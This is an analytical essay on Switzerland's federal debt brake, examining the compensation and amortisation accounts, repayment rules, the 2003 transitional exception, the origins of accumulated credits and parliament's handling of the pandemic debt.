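A lasting fall in receipts would be a much bigger problem than repayment. The government can repay past overspending gradually, but each new budget must still comply with the ceiling. If the economy permanently shrinks by 2.5% and receipts fall from 80 billion to 78 billion francs as a result, the account is debited about 2 billion in the first year, which the government can repay slowly. But once officials lower their estimate of trend GDP, the next ceiling is also 2 billion lower, and the government has to close that gap all at once. That 2 billion is five times the yearly repayment in the earlier example.

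Bodmer and Geier (2006), in *Estimates for the Structural Deficit in Switzerland, 2002 to 2007*, warned that such an immediate adjustment could be painful even for a fairly small deficit. Delaying it requires a special law or a decision by a qualified majority in both chambers. Beljean and Geier later called this aspect of the rule problematic in theory and acknowledged that it had already led to a temporary breach, when the debt brake started in 2003 with an unexpected structural deficit. They thought spreading the adjustment over several years was sensible, but the debt brake had not provided for it.

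### The part with no deadline

The three-year limit keeps budget adjustments from being put off indefinitely, as the Federal Council's review states, but only for the amount above 6%. In the example, the Confederation could leave 4.8 billion francs unpaid for decades without missing a deadline. Repayment of the second account is postponed until this one is back in balance, so even a small lasting shortfall could delay repayment of both.

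But the shortfall can't grow freely. Once the account reaches the threshold, the government has three years to repay any further debit, unless spending has grown enough to raise the threshold. With receipts of 80 billion, the 2% yearly deficit in the 2001 target would add 16 billion to the debt in ten years, more than three times what Article 17 allows the government to leave unpaid. The constitution also still requires the government to repay the full amount. A government that made no effort to repay would be breaking the constitution, but it would be hard to show in which year. The old duty to pay down the debt had the same weakness.

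Soon after the Swiss debt brake came into force, the economist Frank Bodmer tested it in simulations with historical data (*The Swiss Debt Brake: How it Works and What Can Go Wrong*, 2006). He found that the rule worked more or less as intended, and he considered the duty to correct deviations later a genuine sanction. But he concluded that the rule had several weak spots that could keep the accounts from balancing.

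Beljean and Geier reply that the rule coped with unforeseen events during its first decade, but they attribute the good results largely to higher receipts and stronger growth than forecasters had expected. They also warn that a sudden permanent fall in GDP could require cuts large enough to put the rule under pressure. Their evidence shows that the rule worked in a favourable decade, which does not rule out the failures Bodmer had in mind.

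### Whether the duty has ever applied

The Confederation has never had to lower a ceiling under Article 17, and parliament has never had to use the urgent procedure in Article 18. The savings packages of 2003 and 2004 served to bring the budget back into line with the spending rule, not to repay a shortfall in the account.

It was a close call, though. Beljean and Geier publish the receipts, cyclical factor and spending for each year from 2003 to 2011, which makes it possible to calculate what the account would have looked like if it had started at zero and the present rules had applied without exceptions:

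| Million francs | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry under the formula | −1,952 | −1,218 | −224 | +1,766 | +2,617 |
| Running balance | −1,952 | −3,170 | −3,394 | −1,628 | +989 |
| 6% of the year's spending | 2,998 | 3,017 | 3,084 | 3,143 | 3,238 |

On these figures, the account would have been overdrawn for four years and would have crossed the 6% threshold in 2004 and 2005. This did not happen because parliament adopted a transitional rule in 2003 that temporarily permitted the structural deficit. The excess would have been small, at 153 million francs in 2004 and 310 million in 2005, and surpluses in the following boom would have eliminated it before the deadline. But a government that had to follow Article 17 might have spent less in those years, so the table is only a rough guide.

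From 2008 to 2011, the formula gives a surplus of more than 2 billion francs every year. Alliance Sud confirms that the account was never overdrawn in the debt brake's first 20 years. The account still held about 20 billion francs after 2024. To overdraw it in 2025, the Confederation would have had to exceed its recalculated ceiling by about a quarter of a year's spending, and it did not come close to doing so.

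Alliance Sud attributes this record partly to luck, since the Swiss economy had mostly good years between 2003 and 2019. The government also adopted the repayment rules without testing them. The Bundesrat's main simulation, which covered 1988 to 2003, left out the compensation account.

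## The balance since 2003: an early reset, then a large credit

At the end of 2025 the compensation account held 20,043 million francs, almost a quarter of a year's ordinary spending. Five years earlier it had held 29 billion. The booking formula explains only part of this history, because the Confederation has also written the balance down four times, by about 14 billion francs in total.

The balances since 2020 come from the Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Staatsrechnung 2025* (2026), the dispatch that presents the latest accounts to parliament. Those for 2006 and 2012 come from the Council's 2013 review. The figures for 2004, 2005 and 2007 follow from the receipts and spending that Beljean and Geier published.

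| End of year | Balance, billion francs | Write-down, billion francs |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1.8 | |
| 2005 | 3.6 | |
| 2006, before the reset | 6.3 | |
| 2006, after the reset | 0 | 6.3 |
| 2007 | 2.6 | |
| 2012 | 19.4 | 1.0 (in 2010) |
| 2020 | 29.0 | |
| 2021 | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| 2022 | 20.5 | 1.4 |
| 2023 | 20.0 | |
| 2024 | 20.0 | |
| 2025 | 20.0 | |

The balance rose by more than 3 billion a year from 2007 to 2012, and by about 1.2 billion a year over the next eight years. It has since fallen by almost 9 billion. Structural deficits in 2022 and 2023 caused 2.0 billion of that fall, and write-downs by federal decree caused the other 6.9 billion. Surpluses now go to the second account, for exceptional spending, while deficits still count against the compensation account, so its balance can't rise as long as this arrangement lasts.

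### A deficit in the first budget

The slump in receipts left parliament with an unexpected deficit as soon as the debt brake took effect. The Federal Council first asked for spending cuts to keep the 2003 budget under the ceiling. It then became clear that much of the gap would remain even in a normal economy.

Under the rule, the government had to close this gap in the 2004 budget alone. The Federal Council thought that such a large and rapid correction would make the recession considerably worse. The constitution also requires the Confederation to take the business cycle into account in its budget policy, and the Council believed that following the debt brake to the letter would violate that duty.

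The Council therefore proposed the 2003 relief programme, which cut about 3 billion francs from the spending planned for 2004 to 2006. The programme also added a transitional provision to the Financial Budget Act that permitted the existing deficit and set a binding schedule for removing it. The ceiling was 3 billion above normal in 2004, 2 billion in 2005 and 1 billion in 2006, and returned to normal in 2007. A second savings package followed two years after the first. BAK Basel Economics, a consultancy that analysed the packages in advance, expected them to lower GDP by about 0.5%, and closing the whole gap at once would presumably have lowered it more.

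Parliament used the same programme to change the booking rule so that unspent money counted as a credit. Officials also switched to the modified filter for trend GDP. The first real test of the debt brake led to three changes to it. The new booking rule made debits less likely in any year. The new filter helped the government only in a slump, because it requires a larger surplus in a boom.

In the end the government needed much less room than the schedule gave it:

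| Million francs | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the ceiling | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Result against the normal ceiling | −1,218 | −224 | +1,766 |
| Credit against the raised ceiling | 1,782 | 1,776 | 2,766 |
| Balance at year end | 1,782 | 3,558 | 6,324 |

The last figure matches the 6.3 billion that the Federal Council reports for the end of 2006, but only if the account started 2004 at zero. So the Confederation apparently never carried forward the deficit of almost 2 billion from 2003.

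### Why the first credit disappeared

A credit in the account normally means that the government has reduced its debt by that amount, but the 6.3 billion came only from borrowing less than the schedule permitted. Officials had measured spending against a ceiling that itself allowed a structural deficit. At the end of 2005 the account stood at about 3.6 billion francs, and federal debt peaked that year at 130 billion.

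The Federal Council attributes 6.0 of the 6.3 billion to the schedule, which equals the sum of the three increases in the ceiling. The remaining 0.3 billion is the sum of the three results against the normal ceiling. The Confederation reset the account to zero at the end of 2006. If it had kept the credit, a later government could have overspent by 6.3 billion before having to make any correction, although almost none of that sum had reduced debt.

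The reset to zero was less strict than it looks. It erased a credit, but the Confederation had that credit only because of exceptions to the normal ceiling. If the normal ceiling had applied from 2003 without exceptions, the account would have been about 1.6 billion francs overdrawn at the end of 2006, and the government would have had to make up that amount. Because this shortfall was never booked, the Confederation could start again from zero without making it up.

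In 2010 the Confederation made a smaller correction of the same type, when a new rule began requiring the government to offset exceptional spending as well. It deducted 1 billion francs from the account to reflect the deficit that exceptional items had left between 2007 and 2009. Without the deduction, the balance would have overstated how much debt the government had paid off.

### Breach or workable start

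Beljean and Geier concede that the start was technically a temporary breach, but add that closing the gap at once was neither politically feasible nor desirable for the economy. The Federal Council describes it more mildly as postponing the target for reasons of economic policy.

There is a good case for the harsher word. Article 126 allows a higher ceiling for exceptional needs, but the 2003 gap was between ordinary receipts and ordinary spending, the kind of gap the ceiling exists to prevent. The debt brake had no procedure for closing it gradually, so Parliament added one to the act as soon as it needed one. A later majority could do the same.

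On the other hand, politicians had treated the old duty to pay down the debt very differently. The act now set an amount for every year and an end date for the exception. Anyone could check whether the government kept to the act, and the government did so each year with more than 1.7 billion francs to spare. According to Beljean and Geier, before the debt brake nobody could have expected such a large and fast consolidation.

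Luck also helped, because the economy grew strongly from 2004 and receipts recovered with it. Beljean and Geier accept that the government would have found this much harder in conditions like those of the 1990s. The schedule was also generous, allowing an excess of 3 billion in 2004, when the actual excess was 1.2 billion, or about 2.4% of that year's spending. Strict compliance would have been painful, but less so than the government believed when it asked for the exception.

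It seems fairest to call this a breach that parliament handled well. An exception with fixed amounts and an end date did far less damage than quietly ignoring the ceiling would have. But nobody knows whether parliament would have kept to the schedule if receipts had stayed low. The account could not have settled that question, because parliament had changed the standard it measured against.

### Where the 19.4 billion came from

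The account restarted at zero and reached 19.4 billion francs in six years. The Federal Council divides that balance as follows:

| Cause | Billion francs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in forecasting receipts and the business cycle | 12.7 | 65% |
| Spending below budget | 6.3 | 32% |
| Planned surpluses | 0.4 | 2% |

The share of planned surpluses is somewhat misleading, because the Council subtracted the 1 billion write-down of 2010 from that item alone. Before the deduction, planned surpluses came to about 1.4 billion, which was still by far the smallest source.

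Most of the forecasting error came from the withholding tax. The Confederation takes this tax from dividends and interest at source, and taxpayers who declare the income can claim it back. Receipts began to follow a higher trend in 2005, which forecasters missed at first and then underestimated for some time. These errors added 9.0 billion francs to the account, nearly half of the balance. A further 2.9 billion came from the direct federal tax, mainly because forecasters underestimated the boom of 2007 and 2008.

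The account was meant to absorb errors like the one about the boom, since forecasters tend to make the opposite mistake in a downturn. The withholding tax error went in the same direction for several years, so it did not cancel out. A deliberate bias would have done the same, although there is no sign that anyone intended the error.

In the same review, the Council describes budgeted receipts as an unbiased estimate. That may be true over a longer period, but it is difficult to reconcile with 12.7 billion francs of errors that were mostly in one direction. Better forecasts would have raised the ceilings and let parliament spend an average of about 2 billion francs more a year without breaking the rule.

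If receipts forecasts had been too high by the same amount, the account would have been deeply overdrawn and the government would have had to respond. It did not have to respond to forecasts that were too low. The Council argues that the debt brake encourages accurate budgets because a government can no longer gain by overestimating receipts. This is true, but the account gives the government no comparable reason to avoid underestimating them.

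### Why so much money stays unspent

Spending below budget added about 1 billion francs a year. The main cause is the safety margin that offices build into their requests. The law encourages this by requiring them to base requests on careful estimates of their probable needs. The Council also attributes the margin to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

Before the debt brake, supplementary credits used up more of the offices' unspent money. These credits have been smaller since then, so more of the unspent money has reached the account. Some offices also decide not to spend money they could have spent.

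Interest costs are a special case because errors there tend toward underspending. When rates fell, the premiums that buyers paid for older bonds left a lot of interest money unspent. When rates rise, a bond should sell at a discount, which would add to spending, but the Treasury avoids large discounts because of the withholding tax. Rising rates therefore did not cause equally large overruns.

Higher receipts than expected in one year can also lower interest spending in the next. The Treasury plans its borrowing for the coming year from an estimate made during the current year. If more tax arrives than it expected, it needs to borrow less and pays less interest than parliament budgeted. A single forecasting error can therefore produce two credits, first from higher receipts and a year later from unspent interest money.

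In 2013 the Council was considering a change that would spread premiums and discounts over several years. It also expected better receipts forecasts to reduce unspent money, because budgeted spending includes fixed shares of some taxes that go to the cantons and other recipients. It still expected some underspending and saw some use in it, since leftover money can pay for needs that arise during the year.

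Parliament never voted to cut debt by 19.4 billion francs. The Council itself writes that the reduction results indirectly from offices spending less than they are allowed to, rather than directly from parliament's budget decisions. Forecasters contributed twice as much as the offices did, and they had not decided to reduce debt either. Parliament's only decision was its 2001 ruling that surpluses should stay in the account, made when nobody expected large ones.

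### The balance after 2012

The Council expected forecasting errors to shrink after 2012 as methods improved, and offices to keep underspending by about 1 billion a year. The account grew by about 1.2 billion a year up to 2020, which is close to this. That is only indirect evidence that the Council was right, because a different mix of causes could have produced the same total.

After the 2019 accounts, critics took the unused credits as proof that the debt brake keeps spending artificially low. The business federation economiesuisse replied that the unused credits that year clearly came from special effects, not from deliberately overcautious budgeting. That may be right for 2019, but special effects can't explain why spending was below budget in every year from 2003 to 2024.

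The gap between budgeted and actual spending has almost closed recently. Ordinary spending was 0.2 billion francs below budget in 2024 and 0.2 billion above it in 2025. The structural surplus of 1.4 billion in 2025 came from receipts, which exceeded the budget by 1.9 billion. According to the Swiss Federal Council, temporary extra profit tax from the canton of Geneva accounted for 1.5 billion of this. Some of it came from unusually high company profits in 2022 and 2023, and some from provisional tax bills for 2019 to 2024 that the canton had failed to send on time.

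Le News' *Swiss federal government posts surprise surplus in 2025* (2026) notes that the accounts had turned out better than expected for the third year in a row. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, nevertheless rejected the charge of alarmism, saying that only a small part of the Geneva money would carry over into 2026, with nothing after that. Her defence is plausible for this item, since late tax bills are not a lasting source of revenue, but the withholding tax also looked like a run of good luck at first and turned out to be a trend.

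### What it would mean to spend the credit

The surpluses behind the credit have already gone towards reducing debt, so a government would have to borrow 20 billion francs to spend 20 billion of credit. At 0.3%, the average ten-year interest rate in 2025, this would cost 60 million a year. At 2% it would cost 400 million. Using the credit is therefore cheap at the moment, but the cost would rise if the Confederation had to renew the loans at higher rates.

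Members of parliament have suggested several ways to use the surpluses. Martin Landolt wanted to set unused credits aside for stimulus packages in later recessions. He argued that Switzerland had come through the financial crisis better than most countries because its government could afford to support the economy.

The Federal Council rejected this. A stimulus reserve would need a third account alongside the existing two, rules on which account took priority, and a second category of spending outside the ordinary ceiling. The Council doubted that anyone could write clear criteria for using the reserve. It also argued that stimulus packages often arrive after the recovery has begun and are hard to end, and that in a small open economy part of the money is spent on imports.

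The recession of 2009 supports the Council to some extent. Parliament adopted three rounds of stimulus, all within the ordinary ceiling because the budget had been in structural surplus. In 2011 it passed another package to counter the strong franc, again without using the exception for extraordinary needs. But both downturns were mild enough for the ordinary budget to handle, so they provide little evidence about a crisis that it could not handle.

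Roland Fischer proposed in a motion that parliament raise the ceiling in advance by the average underspend. The Council considered both this and the alternative of releasing surpluses every four years compatible with the constitution. A decision every four years would suit temporary priorities, while an automatic increase would suit permanent tasks or tax cuts because people could count on the money each year.

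Fischer's idea looked safer in 2013 than it does now, because an average from ten years of underspending is a poor guide once the offices stop underspending. If parliament had raised the ceiling by 1 billion francs a year and the offices had spent the extra money, the structural deficit of 2023 would have grown from 0.4 billion to 1.4 billion, and the surplus of 2025 would have shrunk to about 0.4 billion.

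### Three possible goals for the debt

Behind these proposals is a more basic disagreement about what the debt brake should achieve. The Council set out three goals in 2013:

| Goal | Extra room in the budget each year | Legal change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reducing the debt | None | None |
| Keep the debt constant in francs | About 1 billion francs | Financial Budget Act |
| Keep the debt constant as a share of GDP | About 2 billion francs | Constitution |

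The constitution requires only the middle goal. The Financial Budget Act, combined with years of low forecasts and unspent money, has produced the stricter one. Parliament could therefore pass an ordinary law allowing future surpluses to fund spending or tax cuts, without amending Article 126. Letting the debt grow with the economy would need the consent of the people and the cantons.

The 2 billion for the last goal is probably too low. It consists of the 1 billion in unspent money and a permitted structural deficit of another 1 billion. To keep debt constant as a share of GDP, the government can let it grow at the same rate as GDP:

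permitted deficit = debt × growth rate of GDP

Debt was 112 billion francs at the end of 2012, so a deficit of 1 billion implies nominal growth of only 0.9% a year. The economy had grown by a nominal 3.1% a year over the previous ten years, and at that rate the permitted deficit would have been about 3.5 billion. The Council was right to be careful about future growth, but its assumption may understate the cost of the stricter goals.

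The Council saw no reason to change course. It argued that further debt reduction would save interest and leave the Confederation better prepared for a crisis, when debt can rise very quickly. It also pointed to voters' strong support for the debt brake. It had given the same answer to two motions, including Fischer's, and to a parliamentary question. It would consider a change only if the disadvantages of the surpluses came to outweigh the benefits.

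The Council did see some of the drawbacks. Money used to reduce debt can't be spent on things that might help the economy grow. The Council also thought that if the government had to raise taxes or make unpopular cuts while the account was still filling up, politicians would be tempted to look for ways around the rule. This is a serious objection to leaving the rule as it is, because a rule that is stricter than it needs to be may lose the support it depends on.

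### The argument today

Alliance Sud (2025) argues that the design of the debt brake has reduced the debt instead of merely slowing its rise. The Federal Council agrees and disputes only whether this is a fault. Alliance Sud also points out that Swiss debt is extremely low by international standards. It thinks the evidence does not support a debt ratio of 60% as the right limit, but even under that limit, Swiss debt could be three times higher. Yet the Confederation plans to hold its debt at its 2021 level until 2060.

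The Council's own review partly supports this. It found no consensus among economists on the best level of debt, and it said the EU had chosen its 60% limit mainly for political reasons. But Alliance Sud's comparison is an argument against the constitutional goal of constant debt, and it does not show that parliament should release the credit while that goal remains in force.

Defenders of the rule cite the interest it saves. According to economiesuisse's *Fact Pack 5* (2025), the Confederation would pay over 4 billion francs more in interest each year without the debt brake. But Fischer's proposal would keep the brake and hold debt constant, so it would put only a small part of that saving at risk.

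The federation also warns of unfunded promises, which it puts at 177% of GDP for old-age provision alone. An ageing population is a good reason to keep debt low, but the credit in the account equals only about 2.3% of GDP, so it would make little difference to a problem of that size. The Council wrote in 2013 that the debt brake can't solve long-term problems such as demographic change, which need reforms in the policy areas concerned.

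If parliament ever freed future surpluses, the Council wanted the new rule to be permanent, because a temporary exception would weaken the principle of binding rules. It also wanted the Confederation to cancel the old credit, apart from the reserve for forecasting errors. In 2013, a reserve of 6% of the ceiling would have meant keeping a little under 4 billion francs and cancelling almost 16 billion.

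Parliament has since redirected the surpluses to paying off pandemic debt, but through a temporary provision. It has also written down part of the old credit, though by much less than the Council wanted. The ceiling in the 2025 accounts is 87.5 billion francs, so a 6% reserve would be about 5.2 billion, and the account holds almost four times as much.

The size of the credit should therefore worry supporters of a strict rule as well as its critics. The government can't plan to spend the 20 billion, but it could run up debits of that amount before it had to lower any ceiling. The three-year deadline would apply only after debits of about 25 billion. In 2002, receipts fell 4 billion short of the budget, which was enough to make parliament rewrite the act. The account could now absorb five shortfalls of that size before the government had to correct for them.

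## The second account for exceptional spending, and the pandemic debt

The compensation account tracks only ordinary spending. When parliament raises the ceiling for exceptional needs, it also raises the limit that officials later compare the year's spending with, so the extra spending causes no debit. Suppose the ceiling is 80 billion francs and parliament adds 5 billion after a natural disaster. The Confederation can then spend 85 billion within the rules, and its debt ends up 5 billion higher. Before 2010, the Confederation did not have to pay that money back.

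Since 2003, the unspent money that the Federal Council had wanted to use for exceptional spending had gone to the compensation account instead. Leaving the resulting debt in place fitted badly with the constitution, which lets parliament raise the spending ceiling but also requires balanced books over time. The Federal Council concedes that these two provisions are in some tension in its 2022 dispatch on repaying the pandemic debt, *Botschaft zur Änderung des Finanzhaushaltgesetzes (Abbau der coronabedingten Verschuldung)*. Parliament had dealt with the problem in March 2009 by adding Articles 17a to 17d to the Financial Budget Act, which took effect in 2010 and created the amortisation account.

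### Conditions for an exemption

Article 15 allows an exemption for an event outside federal control, an accounting change or a payment peak only if the amount is at least 0.5% of the ceiling, or about 440 million francs in 2025. Parliament can exempt the full amount of any cost that reaches this threshold, but the government has to fit smaller costs into the ordinary budget. The 470 million francs that the Federal Finance Administration lists for people from Ukraine in 2026 exceeds that year's threshold by only about 20 million.

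The required majority of all members is 101 of 200 votes in the National Council and 24 of 46 in the Council of States, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

The Federal Council defends the exemption by arguing that no rule can cover every event, and that a disaster would otherwise force cuts in unrelated programmes. It admits that "outside federal control" leaves some room for political interpretation. In *extraordinary Swiss spending meets the Debt Brake*, SWI swissinfo.ch's explainer on the 2024 budget, Frank Marty of economiesuisse worries that politicians will use the exemption for other causes they call crises, such as global warming. The wording doesn't clearly rule this out, since the federal government can't control the global climate. The main deterrent is that parliament has to pay the money back.

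### How the second account works

Officials credit extraordinary receipts to the amortisation account and debit extraordinary spending from it. Alliance Sud gives the sale of 5G mobile phone licences as an example of such receipts. The account excludes receipts that a law reserves for a particular purpose, and any spending those receipts cover.

If the account is in deficit at the end of a year, parliament must make up the amount over the next six financial years by lowering the ceilings for ordinary spending. It decides on the reduction each year with the budget, and the act sets no minimum. The duty differs from the one for the compensation account:

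| | Compensation account | Amortisation account |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Three years for the part above 6% of spending, none for the rest | Six years for the whole deficit |
| Extension | Only by changing the act | By parliament in "special cases" |
| Restart of the clock | None | If the deficit grows by more than 0.5% of the ceiling |
| Urgent procedure | Above the 6% threshold | None |
| Order of repair | First | Waits until the compensation account is out of deficit |

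The Bundesrat considers the rule for exceptional spending the milder of the two. It is milder on the extension and the order of repair, but not on the deadline. Parliament must repay a shortfall of 4 billion francs in the amortisation account within six years, while the same shortfall in the compensation account has no deadline. Parliament repairs both accounts by lowering the same ceiling, so it had to decide which came first.

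During the pandemic, the growing deficit pushed back the repayment deadline. Under Article 17b, the deficit at the end of 2020 had to be paid off by the end of 2026. The much larger deficit at the end of 2021 moved the deadline for the whole amount to 2027, and further growth in 2022 would have moved it to 2028.

This rule is generous to the government. An exemption must itself reach 0.5% of the ceiling, so almost any new one resets the repayment deadline unless repayments or extraordinary receipts in the same year offset it. The new deadline also applies to the old debt, because the government found separate repayment plans for each event too complicated. With a ceiling of 80 billion francs, a government that let the account's deficit grow by half a billion every five years could put off repayment indefinitely without missing a deadline.

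Parliament can also save in advance. Article 17c allows it to lower the spending ceiling to prepare for a deficit it can already foresee, if the compensation account isn't overdrawn. In 2010, 2019 and 2020, the costs became clear only after parliament had adopted the budget, so it set money aside when it approved the accounts. The act has expressly allowed this since 2023.

Article 17d lets officials credit these savings to the amortisation account only to the extent that doing so does not require debiting the compensation account. Suppose parliament lowers the ceiling by 0.5 billion francs. If the year goes as planned, officials credit the full 0.5 billion. If receipts are 0.3 billion lower than planned, only 0.2 billion of the surplus is left, so officials can credit only that amount. Crediting the full 0.5 billion would mean debiting the compensation account by 0.3 billion.

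### Two years of pandemic spending

At the end of 2019 the amortisation account held 4.3 billion francs, thanks to extraordinary receipts and planned surpluses. That balance covered less than a third of the exceptional spending in the first year of the pandemic.

| Billion francs | Extraordinary spending | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | +4.3 |
| 2020 | 14.7 | −9.8 |
| 2021 | 12.3 | −20.3 |
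| 2022 (plans and estimate) | about 9 | about −26 |

The Confederation used only about half of the exceptional credits for 2020 and just under 60% of those for 2021, which implies parliament approved roughly 50 billion over the two years. The estimated balance for 2022 dates from that autumn, when parliament was debating how to repay the debt. In March, the government had calculated a deficit of 29.2 billion, assuming it would spend everything it had planned.

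The amortisation account and the Confederation's debt can change by different amounts. In 2020 the Confederation had a deficit of about 16 billion francs, but it borrowed only about 7 billion on the capital markets and took the rest mainly from its cash reserves. Gross debt rose from just under 97 billion at the end of 2019 to 109 billion two years later, while the amortisation account fell by almost 25 billion. The Bundesrat expects the account balance and debt to move closely together over longer periods.

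On 20 March 2020 Ueli Maurer, then finance minister, told a press conference that the Confederation could spend 42 billion francs thanks to years of surpluses and the debt brake. Alliance Sud calls this a fairy tale about a piggy bank, because the surpluses had already gone towards reducing debt and the aid was possible only through the exemption for exceptional spending. Both points are fair, since the Confederation had no savings to spend but could borrow from a much stronger position than in the 1990s.

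Alliance Sud also argues that if the Confederation had saved the 27.5 billion francs in the compensation account at the end of 2019, it could easily have covered the pandemic deficit, which the group puts at 32.8 billion. By those figures, the savings would have fallen more than 5 billion short unless the Confederation had also invested them well.

### Why the government rejected the six-year deadline

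Repaying 30 billion francs in six years would have taken 5 billion a year. The government counted on 1.3 billion a year from the Swiss National Bank, the central bank. The other 3.7 billion would have had to come from spending cuts or higher taxes, but Parliament had already instructed the Federal Council in September 2020 to propose a solution without tax increases or savings programmes.

*Bundesrätlicher Vorschlag zum Abbau der Covid-19-Schulden (BRG 22.020)* (Heidelberger, 2025) chronicles the debate over the bill from May 2021. The National Council's finance committee warned that the existing deadline could lead to massive budget cuts and harm the recovery. It voted 19 to 0, with 5 abstentions, to propose 15 years instead.

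This was partly a political judgement. Saving 3.7 billion francs would have meant cutting about 4.6% of an 80 billion budget, a smaller share than in the 2003 relief programme, which cut about 3 billion from a budget of around 50 billion. But the 2003 programme dealt with a lasting gap between receipts and spending, and it is harder to justify cutting permanent programmes to pay for a one-off cost.

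Parliament could have extended the deadline without a new law, since the act doesn't define the "special cases" that allow it. But the Bundesrat thought such a long extension belonged in the act so that it would be transparent and binding. More time alone would also not have been enough, because repaying 30 billion francs over 13 years takes 2.3 billion a year. Even with the money from the National Bank, the government would have had to plan a surplus of about 1 billion in every budget.

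### The temporary rule of 2023

Parliament avoided this by changing what counts as repayment. Previously, only planned surpluses went to the amortisation account. Under Article 17e, in force since 1 February 2023, officials credit it with the whole structural surplus in the annual accounts, including unspent money and receipts above forecast, as long as the compensation account is not overdrawn.

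The government expected unspent money, which had averaged 1.05 billion francs a year from 2007 to 2021, to supply the missing billion. With the 1.3 billion from the National Bank, it planned to reduce the deficit by 2.3 billion a year and eliminate it in 11 to 13 years.

The new deadline is the end of 2035. If special developments outside federal control prevent repayment by then, the Federal Council must ask parliament for an extension, to the end of 2039 at the latest. The Council gives a severe recession as an example, even one that leads to no new exceptional spending. Article 17e lapses at the end of July 2040, or earlier if the balance reaches zero.

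Neither date is completely firm. Article 17e covers all exceptional spending in the period, and the six-year deadline of 2010 still applies alongside it. If new exceptional spending increases the deficit by more than 0.5% of the ceiling between 2029 and 2035, the six years start again. A crisis in 2034 could therefore move the deadline to 2040.

The rule required very little of the ordinary budget. Unspent money had been reducing the debt for years and would have continued to do so without a repayment plan, so Article 17e mostly changed which account was credited. The ordinary budget's only real loss was the extra money from the National Bank, which officials have booked as extraordinary receipts since 2021 and which the government therefore can't use for ordinary spending. If parliament had only extended the deadline, the government would have had to plan a surplus of 1 billion francs a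 year on top of the unspent money, and the ordinary budget would have reduced the debt about twice as fast.

### Offsetting the debt against the old credit

The compensation account still held 23.5 billion francs at the end of 2021, so parliament could also have used this credit to cancel some or all of the new deficit. From August to November 2021 the government consulted on two proposals: repaying everything or offsetting half. It received 48 responses. All of them accepted that the act had to change, but they disagreed about how much to repay:

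| Option | Left to repay, billion francs | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Repay everything from future surpluses | 25 to 30 | Swiss People's Party, employers' association, economiesuisse, 8 cantons |
| Offset half against the credit | 12.5 to 15 | Liberals, Centre, 18 cantons, associations of small businesses, farmers and cities |
| Offset as much as possible | 1.5 to 6.5 | Social Democrats, Greens, Green Liberals, trade union federation |
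| Suspend the repayment rule | 0 | Travail Suisse, a union federation |

Most respondents wanted to offset at least half of the debt, but the Federal Council chose full repayment. The Federal Finance Administration (2022) cited the Council's 2013 argument that low debt helps in a crisis. It also expected an ageing population and climate change to strain the budget, and considered low debt an advantage in attracting companies. The government saw no reason to repay less when it could repay everything without drastic measures.

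*Corona Schuldenabbau Bekenntnis zur Schuldenbremse*, by the federation economiesuisse, makes a similar case from interest costs. The Confederation had paid an average of 2 billion francs a year in interest on about 100 billion of debt. At the same rate, the pandemic deficit would cost about half a billion a year.

These are good reasons for keeping debt low, but offsetting would not have added to the debt. It would only have reduced the amount that later parliaments had to repay. Unspent money would still have reduced the debt. In practice, offsetting would mainly have made the National Bank's extra money available for ordinary spending sooner and changed what happened if the expected surpluses failed to appear.

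The government had better arguments against offsetting everything. It feared that doing so would largely disable the 2010 rule at its first serious test. Full offsetting would also have used up the reserve in the compensation account, so that a few years of deficits could trigger the strict three-year deadline. Suspending the rule would also have erased the record. The government uses the two balances together to show how far debt has changed since the debt brake began, and at the end of 2021 they still added up to a credit of 3.2 billion francs.

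The need for a reserve is a much weaker argument against offsetting only half the pandemic debt, which would have left 8.5 to 11 billion francs in the compensation account. Deficits and a write-down have since reduced the actual balance by about 3.5 billion, so the account would still be well above zero.

The finance committees also asked whether offsetting was legal. The Bundesrat concluded that the constitution allows it once, if outside circumstances justify it and the compensation account doesn't fall below zero. Officials keep two accounts because the constitution requires different treatment for exceptional spending, but the accounts were never entirely separate, since the act already provides for repaying exceptional spending from ordinary surpluses.

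### The reversal in parliament

In June 2022 the National Council voted to offset half of the debt and shorten the deadline. It passed the amended bill by 133 votes to 51, with the Swiss People's Party opposed. Its committee expected the rest to be repaid within eight years. A left-wing minority wanted to use the whole credit against the debt, to leave more money for future challenges. Lars Guggisberg of the People's Party wanted to leave the credit alone and also put the National Bank's regular distribution of 660 million francs towards the debt.

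The Federal Council then said, in answer to a parliamentary question, that based on figures up to June the National Bank would pay out nothing at the end of the year. Members of the Council of States pointed out that repayment would take much longer without this money. This made offsetting more attractive, but the chamber voted against it by 28 to 16.

In 2020, Maurer had said that past surpluses made the aid affordable. Now he reminded the Council of States that the compensation account contains no money, and warned that combining the accounts would signal a willingness to loosen control of spending. Peter Hegglin of the Centre party didn't share this fear and supported offsetting half. According to Heidelberger, the debate turned to whether parliament would gain more freedom by keeping the old credit or by quickly getting rid of the new debt.

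The National Council gave way in the same session and rejected offsetting by 105 votes to 83. Guggisberg argued that mixing the accounts contradicted the debt brake that voters had approved. The bill passed its final votes by 152 to 23 in the National Council, with 17 abstentions, and by 45 to 0 in the Council of States. Alliance Sud later wrote that parliament had offset half of the costs, but that was only the National Council's first decision and is not in Article 17e.

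As in 2003, parliament rewrote the act when it faced a large deficit. The majority could easily support full repayment in 2022, even though it seemed the stricter choice, because it expected the surpluses to come without any cuts.

### What it would take to repay by 2035

The surpluses have been much smaller than planned. During 2022 the finance ministry projected a structural surplus of 1.8 billion francs and hoped to apply the new rule to that year's accounts, but the year ended with a structural deficit of about 1.6 billion. Another deficit followed in 2023, so officials had no surplus to credit, while exceptional spending on refugees added to the debt.

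The 2025 accounts from the Federal Finance Administration, or EFV, put the deficit in the amortisation account at between 26 and 27 billion francs at the end of 2024. The changes since 2023 were:

| Million francs | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural surplus | +1,321 | +1,446 |
| Extraordinary receipts less spending | −897 | −925 |
| Reduction in the deficit | 424 | 521 |

The deficit was therefore about 26 billion at the end of 2025. It probably peaked at the end of 2023, at about 27 billion. The government had planned to repay 6.9 billion in the first three years but made little or no net progress.

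The two accounts together now show a deficit of about 6 billion francs, so by the government's own measure, the Confederation has not yet made up for the pandemic. But the total would still be slightly positive without the write-downs the Confederation has made since 2010, which removed 7.9 billion francs from the compensation account.

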